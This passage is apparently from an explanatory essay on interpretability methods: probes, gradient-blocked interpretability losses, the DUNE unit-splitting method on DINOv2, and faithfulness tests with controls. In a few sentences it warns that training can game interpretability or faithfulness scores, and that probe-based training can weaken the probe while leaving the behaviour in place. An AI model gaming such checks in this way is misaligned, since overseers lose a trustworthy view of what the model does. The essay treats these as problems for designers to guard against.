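In an extreme case reported in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of a model, but intervening had by far its clearest effect at one layer. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), inspecting a probe's weights can't establish which features the model uses, because the features most aligned with the weights may not be among them.

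### Whether interpretability should shape training

The main arguments for letting an interpretability loss change a model come from companies that build such systems. Guide Labs argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that constraints are "most effective when present during representation formation", because fine-tuning can only rearrange what pretraining has built. It adds that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same input. A constraint can narrow the choice among these models, but if the gradient is fully blocked, the interpretability loss has no effect on which one training produces.

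Guide Labs did not compare early constraints with late ones when it tested design choices. Liu and Avci's work on a toxicity classifier offers a little support for early constraints, since their attribution loss had more effect when they used it throughout training than when they added it to a finished model. But the gradients from two of Steerling-8B's three interpretability losses are mostly blocked, so the model isn't a simple case of training with unblocked losses.

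Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to choose what a model learns from each example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. A designer who could separate the two effects could keep only the arithmetic. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come after pretraining, when the representations have already formed, so the two companies disagree about timing.

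The argument for blocking the gradient is that training can otherwise lower the interpretability loss by changing the representation until the explanation scores well, without making the explanation any truer. The unused genre entry was a harmless example. With the gradient blocked, the interpretability loss cannot change the representation, so it can improve the explanation's score only by making the explanation fit better. Goodfire accepts that the problem is real, saying that naive attempts to train away an unwanted behaviour through a probe make the probe less effective and leave the behaviour in place.

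Goodfire's own demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by keeping the probe apart from the model in training. The paper uses features inside a language model as rewards for reducing false statements. According to Goodfire, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model and could still detect such statements in the trained model afterwards. Interpretability shapes the training here, but no gradient passes through the probe into the representation it reads, so the design is closer to blocking the gradient than to an auxiliary loss that lets it through.

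Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, though it calls all such solutions hypothetical and notes that the tools may share assumptions. A full block makes this precaution unnecessary because no tool has influenced the model, so any of them can serve as a test.

### Rewriting a finished model

A designer can also reorganise a trained model into more interpretable parts without changing its outputs. The rotation of film and user vectors described earlier is a simple example. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) applies an invertible transformation to the frozen embeddings of models that handle images and text.

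*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the units of a trained image network into subunits. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of units in the layer below. The method collects the network inputs that activate a unit most strongly and groups them by which lower units contributed. It then creates a subunit for each group and divides the original weights among the subunits. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, calls the method ELUDe.

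Suppose a unit with weights (2, 3, 1) responds to both dogs and violins. Dogs activate it through the first input, violins through the second, and both through the third. Splitting the unit gives a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). For a dog picture with inputs (1, 0, 1), the subunits produce 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original activation of 3.

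Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a widely used image network. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's most activating images are. The label score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over all images. Of the sparse autoencoders they compared, the table includes the one with the most coherent units.

| Representation | Classification accuracy (%) | Coherence | Label score |
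|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 84.3 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DUNE subunits | 84.3 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (matching pursuit) | 82.9 | 56.9 | 31.8 |

A panel of vision-language models, asked to judge coherence, ranked DUNE second of 12 representations. The method that came first lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

The unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that the subunits are meaningful, since any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve the sum. The next layer receives only that sum, so the subunits explain where an activation came from but not what later layers do with it. A dog picture still sends the next layer a 3, for example, so the rest of the network can't use this unit to tell dogs from violins any better than before.

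There is some evidence that the subunits affect the output. When Bağcı and colleagues suppressed those most associated with an object, such as a cake, a captioning model left that object out of its caption and kept more of the other objects than it did with the competing methods. DUNE does not yet cover attention heads, and it would not help with a plain matrix-factorization recommender, whose film vectors come from a table with no layer of features below it.

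### Checking a blocked explanation

Designers who keep the gradient block need to test whether the prediction uses the features in the explanation. Guide Labs' definition of a faithful attribution includes a suitable test. The designers calculate, from the explanation alone, how much an edit should change the output. They then make the edit, run the model and compare the actual change with the calculated one. The two should agree within a stated tolerance, and the edited state should be of a kind covered in training.

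The film in the AMCF example has u = (3, 4), and the comedy vector is (1, 0). For a user with q = (1, 0.5), the explanation attributes 3 of the 5 predicted stars to comedy. Removing the comedy part leaves (0, 4) and lowers the predicted rating to 2, a drop of 3 that matches the explanation. The two always match in matrix factorization because the rating is a sum of contributions, so they would match even if the direction had the wrong name.

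The comparison is more informative when the prediction is not linear. Suppose the model caps ratings at 5 and the user is q = (1, 1). The film scores 7, so its rating is 5. The comedy part alone scores 3, so the explanation implies that removing it will lower the rating by 3 stars. But the rating drops by only 1 star, to the 4 that the remaining film (0, 4) scores, because the original score was 2 points above the cap.

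This test matters most for AMCF's explanations for NCF, which combines embeddings with a neural network. These explanations also rely on unfamiliar inputs, because AMCF feeds a genre vector into a network that has only received film vectors. A safer edit would replace a film's comedy coefficient with that of another real film.

Every such test needs a control. One control is an edit of the same size in a random direction, as Sakata and colleagues used. Another is to shuffle the genre lists among the films, refit the interpretation part and compare how well the real and shuffled versions identify users' favourite genres. If the scores are close, the real genres contribute little.

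In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on frozen language models while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. One version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so it could still learn something. But the scores clearly don't require fully learned features, which a study without this control could miss. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance while finding only 7 to 9% of the features.

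These tests have to stay out of the training loss, because a model trained on a faithfulness score may learn to raise it without giving more faithful explanations, as *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) warns.

The explanation should also show how much of the prediction it leaves out, which an average can understate. In the earlier example with two groups of users, comedy contributes 3 stars for both, while the remainder b adds 2 stars for one group and subtracts 2 for the other. If the groups are the same size, b's average contribution is zero, even though b accounts for the entire difference between them. Its root-mean-square contribution, 2 stars, is a better summary. For a single recommendation, the system can show the amount directly, such as 3 stars from comedy and 2 from qualities of the film that the genres don't describe.
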